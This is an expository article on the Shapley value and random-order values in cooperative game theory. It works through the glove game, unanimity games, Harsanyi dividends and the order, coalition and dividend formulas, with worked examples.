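# The Shapley Value and Random-Order Values: Dividing Payoffs with Unanimity Games

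## Coalitional games and marginal contributions

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total that several people have earned together. Each person's share is the average amount they add to the group when members join one at a time, with every order of joining weighted equally. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Random-order values are a wider family, in which some orders may carry more weight than others. Both belong to cooperative game theory, which starts from what groups can achieve together, whereas non-cooperative game theory starts from the moves open to each individual.

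The applications that Krell lists in *The Work*, a set of summaries of Shapley's papers, include aircraft landing fees, the costs of the Tennessee Valley Authority and the power of a corporation's stockholders. Each involves a joint total, or a joint power to decide, with no natural division among the members. Equal shares ignore that one member may have been indispensable and another idle. Paying each member what the group would lose without him accounts for this difference, but the payments rarely match the total. If two partners earn 100 together and nothing apart, each is owed the whole 100 under this rule, which makes 200 in all. Shapley instead had the partners arrive one after the other, credited the second with 100 and the first with nothing, and averaged over both orders.

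### The model

A coalitional game consists of a finite set N of n players and a number v(S) for every coalition S, meaning every subset of N. The number v(S) is the worth of S, the total its members can earn without outside help. The empty coalition has worth v(∅) = 0, and N itself is called the grand coalition. A three-player game takes seven numbers to describe, and a ten-player game takes 1,023. Many authors call v the characteristic function and say the game has "transferable utility".

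Letting the members of S split v(S) in any way they like assumes, as Serrano explains in *Cooperative Games* (2007), that they can use money to transfer payoff between players at a rate of one to one. If two players are worth 1 together, they can then agree on (1, 0), (½, ½) or anything between. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained that this requires players to measure their utility on the same scale and be able to transfer it freely. When they cannot, each coalition has a whole set of feasible payoff lists, which a single number cannot describe.

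The question is then how to divide v(N) among the players once the grand coalition has formed. That it forms is a further assumption, which is most natural in a superadditive game, where two coalitions with no members in common always earn at least as much together as they do separately. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, assumes superadditivity throughout, on the ground that cooperation is usually beneficial or at least harmless. Serrano points out that without superadditivity the players might earn more in several separate groups, so dividing v(N) would give them less in total than they could have had.

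### The glove game

Shapley's 1967 paper contains a small market that serves well as an example. Some traders own one left glove each and others one right glove each. A pair fetches a dollar and an odd glove fetches nothing, so a coalition is worth the number of pairs it can assemble. In the three-player version, player 1 has a left glove and players 2 and 3 have a right glove each. Writing v(12) for the worth of the coalition of players 1 and 2, and so on, the game is

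v(12) = v(13) = v(123) = 1,

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = v(23) = 0.

Player 1 is clearly in the strongest position because the other two are competing for the only left glove, but how much he should receive is less clear. Under perfect competition, the price of a right glove would fall to zero because right gloves are in oversupply, and player 1 would get the whole dollar. That is also the only division in the core, the set of efficient payoff lists that give every coalition at least its own worth.

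These seven numbers leave out nearly everything the three traders would think about while bargaining, including who makes the first offer, who can wait, and whether players 2 and 3 agree beforehand on a common price. Serrano presents this omission as the last step in a series of abstractions. A full game tree lists every move and what each player knows when making it. Dropping the timing and the information leaves a table of strategies and their payoffs, and dropping the strategies too leaves only the worths. He defends this approach on the grounds that predictions from detailed bargaining models can be highly sensitive to the details, so conclusions that do not depend on them are useful.

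The function v leaves out information about process, which Shapley illustrated with a larger glove market. Suppose there are two left gloves and three right ones. The owners of right gloves face ruinous competition, but if two of them withdrew from the market, the remaining one would have the advantage over the two owners of left gloves. The market would then produce only one pair instead of two, so the traders as a group would be worse off. Shapley nevertheless thought the threat credible enough to raise the price of right gloves. v includes the worths of the smaller markets, which make this threat possible, but not whether anyone would try to withdraw.

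The model also doesn't represent how outsiders' actions might change what a coalition earns. Serrano's version assumes that players outside S cannot prevent S from getting v(S), while Shapley defined v(S) as what S can assuredly win whatever the others do. This limitation doesn't matter in the glove game, because no outsider can spoil a pair that two traders already hold. But suppose three boats fish the same bay. What boats 1 and 2 can earn depends on how hard boat 3 fishes, yet v(12) is a single number. On Shapley's definition, it is the catch left to them when boat 3 does its worst, even if boat 3 would ruin itself. Shapley recognized that this makes the worths too pessimistic when threats hurt the people who make them. He pointed to a modified v, devised by the economist John Harsanyi, that takes such threats into account. The rest of the calculation then proceeds as before.

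### Marginal contributions and the six orders

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain him is v(S ∪ i) − v(S), the amount he adds to its worth by joining. A player has one marginal contribution for each coalition he could join. In the glove game, player 1 adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to each of {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. Player 2 adds 1 to {1} and nothing to the empty coalition, {3} or {1, 3}. Player 3's marginal contributions are the same as player 2's, with the roles of 2 and 3 swapped. So a right glove adds a dollar to a coalition that has the left glove but no right one, and nothing to any other coalition.

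An order of arrival settles which of these contributions counts. The players join one at a time, and each receives his marginal contribution to the coalition of those who came before him. The resulting list of payoffs is the marginal vector of that order. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Worth after each arrival | Marginal vector (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
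| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

The dollar always goes to the player who completes the pair. Player 1 does so unless he arrives first, so four of the six orders give (1, 0, 0). When he arrives first, the dollar goes to whichever right-glove holder comes next, which is player 2 in one order and player 3 in the other. The average of the six vectors, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), is the Shapley value of the game. As Dehez remarks, the n! marginal vectors of a game need not all be distinct, and here the six orders produce only three distinct vectors.

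Every row adds up to 1, and this is no accident of the example. Let the players arrive in the order i₁, i₂, …, iₙ. Their payoffs are

v(i₁) − v(∅), v(i₁i₂) − v(i₁), …, v(N) − v(N \ iₙ).

When these differences are added, every worth between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is v(N) − v(∅). This equals v(N) because the empty coalition is worth zero. The argument uses no other property of v, so it holds in every game. It also holds for any weighted average of marginal vectors, as long as the weights add up to one. Arrival orders therefore avoid the problem of the two partners, whose claims on the full group added up to twice what there was to share.

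Another of Shapley's examples from 1967 has payoffs that are less all-or-nothing. A landlord owns a cornfield but does no work, and the other players are landless peasants. A coalition without the landlord is worth nothing, and a coalition of the landlord and ℓ peasants is worth f(ℓ), the value of the crop they produce. Suppose there are three peasants and the crop is worth 6 with one of them working, 10 with two and 12 with all three. If the landlord arrives second, the peasant before him gets 0, he gets 6, and the last two peasants get 4 and 2, the value each adds to the crop. If the landlord arrives last, he gets all 12. The payoffs add up to 12 in both orders, but the landlord's share is twice as large in the second, which is a good reason not to base the division on a single order.

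### Values and their two readings

A value φ is a rule that assigns a payoff φᵢ(v) to every player i in every game v. Many rules fit this definition. Splitting v(N) equally is a value, and in the glove game it gives each player a third. Paying each player what he can earn alone is also a value, and in the glove game it pays everyone nothing. Another value applies the marginal vector of one fixed order to every game. With the order 1, 2, 3, it gives the whole dollar in the glove game to player 2, only because of his place in the order. Choosing among such rules requires further conditions, called axioms.

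The definition does require a single answer, which the founders of the theory had not offered. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Their solution for games in this form, the stable set, is generally a set of payoff lists, and it can be awkward. Lucas (1968), in *On Solutions for n-Person Games*, described a five-person game whose only solution is a non-convex set. Shapley deduced his value in *Notes on the N-Person Game — II* (1951), an 18-page note for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. According to Krell, a table in the note works through three-person games, first those with a constant sum and then the general case. Shapley published *A value for n-person games* in 1953.

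Game theory assumes that players can put a utility on every prospect that may come out of a play. Shapley opened his 1953 paper by arguing that these prospects should include having to play a game, since otherwise the theory could handle only fairly simple situations, in which games do not depend on other games. A firm deciding whether to enter a market, for instance, needs some figure for what its position there would be worth before any bargaining has begun, and on this reading a value is that figure. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, described it as an a priori opinion of what playing is worth to a player, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an a priori evaluation of his prospects. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, made the idea exact by showing that the Shapley value is a person's utility for playing a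 game if and only if that person is neutral to both ordinary risk and "strategic risk", roughly the uncertainty about what he will get out of dealing with the other players.

The other reading is fair division, in which a value tells an arbitrator how to share out the proceeds. Serrano takes this view and describes Shapley as having looked for a fair and unique way to distribute a surplus. That description fits the later use of the value better than it fits the opening of the 1953 paper. Dehez combines the two readings more carefully. In his account, Shapley first asked what a player may reasonably expect, but the result is more of a normative tool because Shapley required the players' evaluations to add up to the total and to treat equals equally. By 1967 Shapley himself was writing of "fair division", in quotation marks, when he shared out the landlord's crop.

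In the glove game, player 2's 1/6 can be read as a prospect or as a fair share. As a prospect, it is what playing the game is worth to him beforehand, though he may well end up with nothing, since one right glove will have no partner. As a fair share, it is money he should receive even if his glove is the one left over. Some games suit only one reading. In Serrano's example of a parliament with 100 seats, one party holds 35 and five others hold 13 each, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has the 51 votes needed to pass a bill. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it arrives third or fourth. The average of these contributions makes sense as a measure of the party's power, whether or not there is anything to divide.

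Under the prospects reading, unlike the fair-division reading, the players' separate expectations need not add up to v(N). In the glove game, if player 1 expects to arrive last, he values his position at 1. If player 2 expects player 1 to arrive first and himself second, he also values his position at 1, so together they expect two dollars when only one is available. This cannot happen when all the players assign the same probabilities to the arrival orders, because the marginal contributions in every order sum to exactly v(N).

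## Unanimity games and Harsanyi dividends

The two partners who earn 100 together and nothing apart are easy to pay. Each needs the other and neither brings anything of his own, so 50 each is the obvious division. A unanimity game is the general form of this situation. For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T has the worths

u_T(S) = 1 if S contains every member of T, and u_T(S) = 0 otherwise.

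The partners are playing the game 100·u_12. In any unanimity game u_T, players outside T add nothing to any coalition's earnings, and the members of T are interchangeable, since a coalition missing any one of them earns nothing. Every game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a number, and these numbers are called the game's dividends.

### The basis

The games on N form a vector space, with addition and multiplication by a number applied to each coalition's worth. A game is a list of 2^n − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, so the space has 2^n − 1 dimensions. There are also 2^n − 1 unanimity games, so they form a basis if they are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them gives every coalition a worth of zero unless all the coefficients are zero. Every game is then a combination of unanimity games in exactly one way.

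Suppose, on the contrary, that some combination with coefficients α_T, not all zero, gives every coalition a worth of zero. Among the coalitions with a non-zero coefficient, let R be one with the fewest members. The worth of R in the combination is the sum of the coefficients α_T over the coalitions T contained in R, since these are the ones with u_T(R) = 1. Every proper subset of R has fewer members than R, so its coefficient is zero. The worth of R is therefore α_R, which is not zero, a contradiction. The unanimity games are independent, so they are a basis.

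Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018), in *Games with Identical Shapley Values*, credit this result to Shapley's 1953 paper and construct many other bases. For each group of players, they fix a number k and define a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains exactly k members of the group and 0 otherwise. This is a unanimity game when k is the size of the group. If the group is {1, 2} and k = 1, a coalition is worth 1 when it contains exactly one of the two players, so the game is u_1 + u_2 − 2u_12.

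### Two formulas for the dividends

The dividend Δ_T of a coalition T is the coefficient of u_T when v is written as a sum of unanimity games. Since u_T(S) equals 1 exactly when T lies inside S, the worth of any coalition is

v(S) = Σ Δ_T, summed over all non-empty T ⊆ S.

A coalition's worth is thus the total of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it, its own included. Moving the other dividends to the left-hand side gives the recursive formula

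Δ_T = v(T) − Σ Δ_R, summed over all non-empty R ⊂ T with R ≠ T.

The calculation starts from single players and works up. Up to three players the results are

Δ_1 = v(1),

Δ_12 = v(12) − v(1) − v(2),

Δ_123 = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3).

The landlord's farm has four players, a landlord and three peasants, and the crop is worth 6, 10 or 12 when one, two or three peasants work the land. By the recursion, the landlord and one peasant have a dividend of 6. The landlord and two peasants have a dividend of 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, because the second peasant adds only 4 to the crop. The dividends of the three pairs add up to 18 and those of the three trios to −6, so the dividend of all four players is 12 − 18 + 6 = 0. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) gives a similar example in which the players are motorway segments and worth is toll revenue.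 Two pairs of segments, with dividends of 60 and 30, account for all the revenue of a larger group, so that group's dividend is zero.

The pattern of signs in Δ_123 holds in general. A coalition with t members has the dividend

Δ_T = Σ (−1)^(t−s) v(S), summed over all S ⊆ T,

where s is the number of players in S. One takes v(T), subtracts the worths of the subsets that are one player smaller, adds those that are two players smaller, and so on. The proof, which follows the derivation in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026), replaces each v(S) on the right by the sum of the dividends inside S. Each dividend Δ_R then appears once for every S that lies between R and T, with the sign (−1)^(t−s). Let k be the number of players in T but not in R. A set S between the two contains j of those k players for some j, and there are "k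 choose j" ways to pick them. The total coefficient of Δ_R is

Σ (k choose j) (−1)^(k−j), summed over j from 0 to k,

which equals (1 − 1)^k by the binomial theorem. That is 0 whenever k is at least 1. When k = 0, R is T itself and the coefficient is 1, so only Δ_T survives.

Recovering terms from their sums in this way is called Möbius inversion. August Möbius used it in number theory in 1832, and Gian-Carlo Rota extended it in 1964 to a wide class of partial orders, such as the ordering of coalitions by inclusion. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) traces this history and extends both Möbius inversion and Shapley values to directed graphs without cycles. There, a node's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all the nodes upstream of it.

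Dividends contain the same information as the worths, but sometimes in a shorter form. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) calls a game "k-additive" if every coalition of more than k players has a dividend of zero. In a 1-additive game, each coalition earns the sum of what its members earn alone. The landlord's game has four players and is 3-additive. A 2-additive game with ten players takes 55 numbers to describe, 10 for the single players and 45 for the pairs, while a general ten-player game takes 1,023.

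### The dividends of the glove game

For the glove game the recursion gives:

| Coalition | Worth | Dividends of its proper subsets, added up | Its own dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 123 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

So Δ_12 = Δ_13 = 1, Δ_123 = −1, and the game is

v = u_12 + u_13 − u_123.

The alternating sum gives the same answer for the grand coalition: 1 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = −1.

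Δ_123 is negative because it corrects an overcount. Player 1 can make a pair of gloves with either player 2 or player 3, and each pair earns a dollar. The dividends of these two coalitions add up to 2, but the grand coalition has only one left glove, so it can sell only one pair. Player 3's glove duplicates player 2's, and Δ_123 subtracts the extra dollar. If player 1 owned two left gloves, v(123) would be 2, the dividends of the two smaller coalitions would account for all of it, and Δ_123 would be 0. The −2 on the landlord's farm has the same cause, except that the second peasant's labour only partly duplicates the first's.

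### Marginal contributions and null players

Dividends are also a convenient way to write marginal contributions. Let S be a coalition and i a player outside it. The worth of S ∪ i is the sum of the dividends of all its non-empty subsets. The subsets that leave out i are the subsets of S, and their dividends add up to v(S). What remains is

v(S ∪ i) − v(S) = Σ Δ_(R ∪ i), summed over all R ⊆ S, with the empty set included.

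A player's marginal contribution to S is therefore the sum of the dividends of all coalitions that contain him and whose other members, if any, are in S. When player 2 joins player 1 in the glove game, he contributes Δ_2 + Δ_12 = 0 + 1 = 1. When he joins players 1 and 3, he contributes Δ_2 + Δ_12 + Δ_23 + Δ_123 = 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

The formula gives a test for null players, those whose marginal contributions are all zero. A player is null exactly when every coalition that contains him has a dividend of zero. If all those dividends are zero, each of his marginal contributions is a sum of zeros. Conversely, suppose that player i is null but some coalition containing him has a non-zero dividend, and let T be a smallest such coalition. His marginal contribution to T \ i is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of T that contain him. Every one of these subsets except T is smaller than T and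 has a dividend of zero, so the sum is Δ_T. Since Δ_T is not zero, this contradicts the assumption that i is null.

If a fourth trader with no glove joins the glove market, the number of non-empty coalitions rises from 7 to 15. The eight new coalitions all contain this trader and have zero dividends, so the game is still u_12 + u_13 − u_123.

Dividends can be used to identify symmetric players as well as null players (Casajus 2012, *Shapley*, lecture slides). Players i and j are symmetric exactly when Δ_(R ∪ i) = Δ_(R ∪ j) for every coalition R that contains neither of them. In the glove game, players 2 and 3 are symmetric because Δ_2 = Δ_3 and Δ_12 = Δ_13.

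Dehez reports a related result about necessary players. Player i is necessary for player j if j adds nothing to any coalition that lacks i. Every coalition with j but without i then has a dividend of zero. This follows from the test for null players, because j is null in the smaller game without i. In the glove game, player 1 is necessary for both other players, so Δ_2, Δ_3 and Δ_23 must be zero. The landlord is also necessary for all his peasants.

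### Positive games

A game is positive if none of its dividends is negative. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-player example in which players 1, 2 and 3 jointly create two goods and players 4 and 5 jointly create one. This is the game 2u_123 + u_45, and its nonzero dividends are 2 and 1. According to Dehez, positive games arise in river, queueing and liability problems.

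Every positive game is convex, which means that a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition he joins grows. His marginal contribution to a coalition S is a sum of dividends. If S lies inside a larger coalition S′, the sum for S′ contains all the same dividends plus others that are not negative, so it cannot be smaller. The marginal contributions are also never negative, so adding players never lowers a coalition's worth.

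A game with no negative dividends is convex, but a convex game can have a negative dividend. Suppose that three neighbours each need a ladder that costs 1, and that any group of them can share one. A coalition of s neighbours saves s − 1. A neighbour adds nothing to the empty coalition, 1 to a single neighbour and 1 to a pair, so the game is convex. Each pair has a dividend of 1 and the three together save 2, so Δ_123 = 2 − 3 = −1. The glove game also has a negative dividend, but it is not convex, because player 2 adds 1 to {1} and nothing to {1, 3}.

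A negative dividend for a single player matters less. Dehez points out that subtracting from each coalition's worth what its members could earn alone sets the single players' dividends to zero and leaves all other dividends unchanged. If a trader arrived at the market owing a dollar, his own dividend would be −1, but the other dividends would stay the same, and the debt would not affect whether the game is convex.

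Every game is the difference of two positive games. The first collects the terms with positive dividends, and the second collects the terms with negative dividends and reverses their signs. For the glove game, these are u_12 + u_13 and u_123. The first is the market in which player 1 has two left gloves, and the second accounts for the dollar by which that market's total exceeds the real one's when all three players are present. An additive value's payoffs in a game v are its payoffs in the first positive game minus its payoffs in the second, so its payoffs in positive games determine its payoffs in all games. In the geometric terms of *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* (2020), the dividends are coordinates for the space of games, and the positive games are the region where no coordinate is negative.

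### Harsanyi's syndicates

So far a dividend is only a coefficient, but John Harsanyi gave it an economic meaning in papers of 1959 and 1963. *The grand surplus value* (Besner, 2022) describes his model, in which every player belongs simultaneously to all the coalitions that contain him, called syndicates. Each syndicate guarantees its members a payment, the dividend, on top of whatever they receive from their other syndicates. A syndicate's dividend is what it creates beyond the dividends of the smaller syndicates inside it. The payments are feasible because the dividends of all the syndicates within S add up to exactly v(S). Harsanyi showed that if each syndicate splits its dividend equally, the players receive their Shapley values.

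Harsanyi dividends also apply to games without transferable utility. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart 1994) describes Harsanyi's 1963 solution for such games, in which each coalition still has a single dividend. Each member of a coalition S has a weight that makes his utility comparable with the others'. His payoff in S, multiplied by this weight, is the sum of the dividends of the coalitions within S that include him. Harsanyi's *Papers in Game Theory* presents the solution as a generalisation of both the Shapley value and Nash's bargaining solution.

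The syndicate story suits a game like 2u_123 + u_45, where two teams each make something that no part of the team could make. It is harder to believe in the glove game, where the syndicates {1, 2} and {1, 3} have each guaranteed a dollar using the same left glove. The three-player syndicate has to collect a dollar from its members to cover these promises, and it is not obvious why anyone would join a syndicate that only charges its members. Harsanyi's arithmetic is still correct, but the story fails because the two pairs, unlike teams with separate projects, cannot both pay out at once.

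Positive dividends can mislead as well. Suppose the market has two left gloves and two right ones, each with a different owner. Each of the four possible matching pairs has a dividend of 1. Any three traders can make only one pair but contain two of the possible pairs, so each of the four trios has a dividend of 1 − 2 = −1. The four traders together are worth 2, and their dividend is 2 − 4 + 4 = 2. Two separate pairs would also earn 2 in total, so this dividend does not measure what the four gain by trading as one group. It equals their whole worth because the dividends of the pairs and trios sum to zero.

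Besner notes that Harsanyi pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed instead that each player belongs to only one coalition. Besner's own model is intended for goods like patents and software that several groups can use at the same time. In it, a coalition that forms rules out the smaller coalitions inside it, but overlapping coalitions may exist together and each earns its full worth. The quantity to divide is then v(N) minus the worths of all the coalitions that lack exactly one player. In the glove game this is 1 − 1 − 1 − 0 = −1, the same as Harsanyi's dividend. On the landlord's farm it is 12 − 10 − 10 − 10 − 0 = −18, against a dividend of 0. How much a coalition adds therefore depends on which other coalitions are assumed to exist alongside it, which v does not specify. Harsanyi's model also assumes that outsiders have no effect, which rules out cases like the three boats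 in one bay.

Dividends are also hard to calculate in practice. The dividend of T depends on the worth of every coalition inside T, and most of these coalitions never form, so nobody observes what they would earn. Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, gives the example of a joint project with too many participants to find the cost for every subgroup, and he generalises the Shapley value to games in which some worths are unknown. Because a dividend is an alternating sum of worths, an error in v(S) changes the dividend of every coalition that contains S by the full size of the error. In a ten-player game, a mistake about what one player could earn alone alters 512 dividends.

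Suppose that players 1 and 3 in the glove game have never dealt with each other, so v(13) is an unknown number x between 0 and 1, while the other worths are unchanged. Then Δ_13 = x and Δ_123 = −x, so the game is u_12 + x(u_13 − u_123). If x is 0, player 3 is a null player. If x is 1, players 2 and 3 are interchangeable. In both cases, the three players together earn one dollar.

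## The Shapley value and its three formulas

The glove game equals u_12 + u_13 − u_123. If the members of each coalition split its dividend equally, player 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 of the dollar, and players 2 and 3 get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. These payoffs match the average over the six arrival orders. The two methods agree in every game, and averaging over coalitions also gives the same payoffs. The Shapley value therefore has an order formula, a coalition formula and a dividend formula.

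### From orders to coalitions

For the order formula, let all n! arrival orders be equally likely, and let P be the set of players who arrive before player i. The value to i is the amount he adds to P on average:

φ_i(v) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ i) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders.

Player i's payoff in an order depends on who came before him, but not on the sequence in which they came, so many orders pay him the same amount. The coalition formula groups these orders together. Let S be a coalition of s players that includes i. He completes S on arrival when the other s − 1 members have all come before him and the remaining n − s players all come after him. The earlier players can arrive in (s − 1)! sequences and the later ones in (n − s)!. With five players and S = {1, 2, 3}, for example, player 3 completes S in 2! × 2! = 4 of the 120 orders: players 1 and 2 come first in either sequence, and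 players 4 and 5 come last in either sequence. Dividing the count by n! gives the weight of S:

φ_i(v) = Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] · [v(S) − v(S \ i)], summed over all S that include i.

Narahari writes the same formula in *The Shapley Value* (2012) in terms of the coalition C that i joins. C has one fewer player than S, so the weight becomes c!(n − c − 1)!/n!, where c is the number of players in C. This weight is the probability that the players who arrive before i are exactly the members of C.

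With three players, the weight is 2/6 for a player alone, 1/6 for each pair and 2/6 for all three. In the glove game, player 1 adds a dollar unless he is alone, and player 2 adds one only when he joins player 1 and nobody else. So

φ_1 = 2/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 1 + 2/6 · 1 = 2/3,

φ_2 = 2/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 0 + 2/6 · 0 = 1/6,

and player 3 gets the same as player 2. Narahari works through the game with every worth multiplied by 300 and arrives at (200, 50, 50). Shapley's 1967 table of glove markets has 0.667 for the owner of the only left glove and 0.167 for each owner of a right one.

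### Drawing a size first

The coalition formula gives each coalition size from 1 to n the same total weight, 1/n. Player i belongs to (n − 1 choose s − 1) coalitions of size s, since his s − 1 partners come from the n − 1 other players. Each of these coalitions has weight (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, and multiplying this by the number of coalitions gives 1/n.

Dehez turns this into a second random procedure, which does not involve arrivals. It first draws a size between 1 and n, with all sizes equally likely. Then, for each player, it draws one of the coalitions of that size that contain him, again with equal chances, and gives him his marginal contribution to it. His expected payoff is his Shapley value.

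Drawing the size first matters because making all the coalitions containing a player equally likely gives the Banzhaf value instead. Shapley's 1967 paper doesn't make this distinction when it describes his value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Feys (2026) compares the Banzhaf value and several other alternatives with Shapley's in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*. In the glove game, each player belongs to four coalitions. Player 1 adds a dollar to three of his, and players 2 and 3 each add a dollar to one of theirs, so the Banzhaf payoffs are (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). They add up to 5/4, but there is only one dollar to share.

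The gap between the two procedures widens as the game grows, because most coalitions are of medium size. In a ten-player game, each player belongs to 512 coalitions, and 420 of them have between four and seven members. Giving all coalitions equal chances would put 82% of the weight on these sizes, whereas Dehez's procedure puts 40% on them. The amount a player can earn alone has a weight of 1/10 in his Shapley value but only 1/512 in his Banzhaf value.

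Dehez calls both Shapley procedures fair, in the sense that they treat all players equally beforehand. When players arrive in order, the payoffs add up to v(N) on every draw, but when each player draws his own coalition, only the expected payoffs do. In the glove game, if the coalition size is 1, nobody gets anything. If it is 3, player 1 gets a dollar and the others get nothing. If it is 2, player 1 gets a dollar and players 2 and 3 each get one with probability 1/2, so the total ranges from one to three dollars. The average total is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, but an arbitrator who used this procedure would often have too much money or too little.

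### The last to arrive

The dividend formula comes from applying the order formula to a unanimity game u_T. As the players arrive in some order, the worth of the growing coalition stays at 0 until it contains all of T, and is 1 from then on. The last member of T to arrive raises the worth from 0 to 1, so he gets 1 and everybody else gets 0.

In a random order, each member of T is equally likely to come last among T. For any two members i and j, swapping their places turns each order in which i comes last among T into one in which j does, and swapping again restores the original, so there are equally many orders of each kind. The order formula therefore gives 1/|T| to each member of T, where |T| is the number of players in T, and nothing to anyone else.

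The step from unanimity games to all games uses linearity. A marginal contribution is the difference between two worths. When one adds two games together, the marginal contributions add up too, and when one multiplies a game by a number, they grow by the same factor. Averages over orders behave in the same way. Since v is the sum of the games Δ_T · u_T, the order formula gives

φ_i(v) = Σ Δ_T/|T|, summed over all T that contain i.

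The argument works just as well when some of the dividends are negative.

The two formulas are related even before any averaging. In a single order, a player's marginal contribution is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions that contain him and whose other members have already arrived. These are exactly the coalitions in which he is the last to arrive. Each order thus hands every dividend, whole, to one player, a result that Dehez credits to Derks, Haller and Peters (2000). In the glove game the dividends go to these players:

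| Order of arrival | Who gets Δ_12 = 1 | Who gets Δ_13 = 1 | Who gets Δ_123 = −1 | Payoffs (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

In the order 2, 1, 3, player 3 gains a dollar for the pair he could form with player 1 but loses it because player 1 is already paired with player 2 and only one pair can form. Down the columns, each member of {1, 2} gets Δ_12 three times, each member of {1, 3} gets Δ_13 three times, and each of the three players gets Δ_123 twice. Player 1's average over the six orders is therefore 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 2/3, and player 2's is 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6, the same payoffs that equal splitting gave.

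Dehez reports that Shapley went the other way in 1953 and obtained the coalition formula from the dividend formula. One way to do this is to replace every dividend by its alternating sum of worths. If S contains i, then v(S) appears in the dividend of every T that contains S, with the sign (−1)^(t−s). Let k be the number of players in T but not in S. The total coefficient of v(S) in φ_i(v) is then

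Σ (n−s choose k) (−1)^k/(s + k), summed over k from 0 to n − s.

Since 1/(s + k) is the integral of x^(s+k−1) from 0 to 1, the binomial theorem turns this sum into the integral of x^(s−1)(1 − x)^(n−s) from 0 to 1, which equals (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!. The same steps for S \ i, which lacks player i, give the same number with a minus sign. The two terms add up to the weight of S times i's marginal contribution to S.

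The integral can also be read as an average over random arrival times. Suppose each player arrives at a time chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If player i arrives at time x, each other player has already arrived with probability x. The probability that the players already there are exactly the other members of S is x^(s−1)(1 − x)^(n−s), and averaging over x gives the weight of S. The probability that all the other members of T have arrived is x^(t−1), and its average is 1/t, player i's share of Δ_T in the dividend formula.

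The Shapley value splits the dividend of each coalition T equally among the members of T. Dividing v(N) equally among all n players amounts to splitting every dividend equally among all of them, including those outside T. Feys shows that any linear and efficient value that pays symmetric players equally is a mixture of these two ways of splitting, in proportions that may vary with the size of T.

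### Games with identical Shapley values

A ten-player game consists of 1,023 numbers, and the Shapley value reduces them to ten, so many games have the same Shapley value. By linearity, two games have the same value exactly when their difference is a game whose Shapley value is zero for every player. Every list of n payoffs is the Shapley value of some game, for instance the one in which each player earns his payoff alone and cooperation adds nothing. The games whose value is zero for every player therefore form a subspace of dimension 2^n − n − 1 in the (2^n − 1)-dimensional space of games, as Béal and colleagues explain, following work by Kleinberg and Weiss in 1985. That is 4 dimensions out of 7 with three players and 1,013 out of 1,023 with ten.

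Two three-player games show how different games with the same Shapley value can be. In the unanimity game u_N, the players earn a dollar only if all three cooperate, and each gets 1/3. In the majority game, any two players can earn the dollar, and the third adds nothing. The majority game's dividends are 1 for each pair and 1 − 3 = −2 for all three together, so each player again gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. But every player has a veto in u_N, while no player has one in the majority game. Any division of the dollar without negative payments is in the core of u_N, because no smaller coalition can earn anything. The majority game has an empty core, as Serrano notes. Under any division, some pair receives less than the dollar it could earn on its own.

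The difference between the two games is a game in which each pair is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Béal and colleagues call this a "scapegoat" game, because a coalition produces something only when one member of the group is missing. It belongs to the family from which they build their bases, where a coalition is worth 1 if it has exactly k members of a group O, and 0 otherwise. They call the members of O oligarchs, and k is smaller than the number of oligarchs. As the players arrive, the kth oligarch gains 1, the next one loses 1, and everyone else gets nothing. Each oligarch is equally likely to be in either position, so his average payoff is zero. If k = 1, they call the game "dog eat dog".

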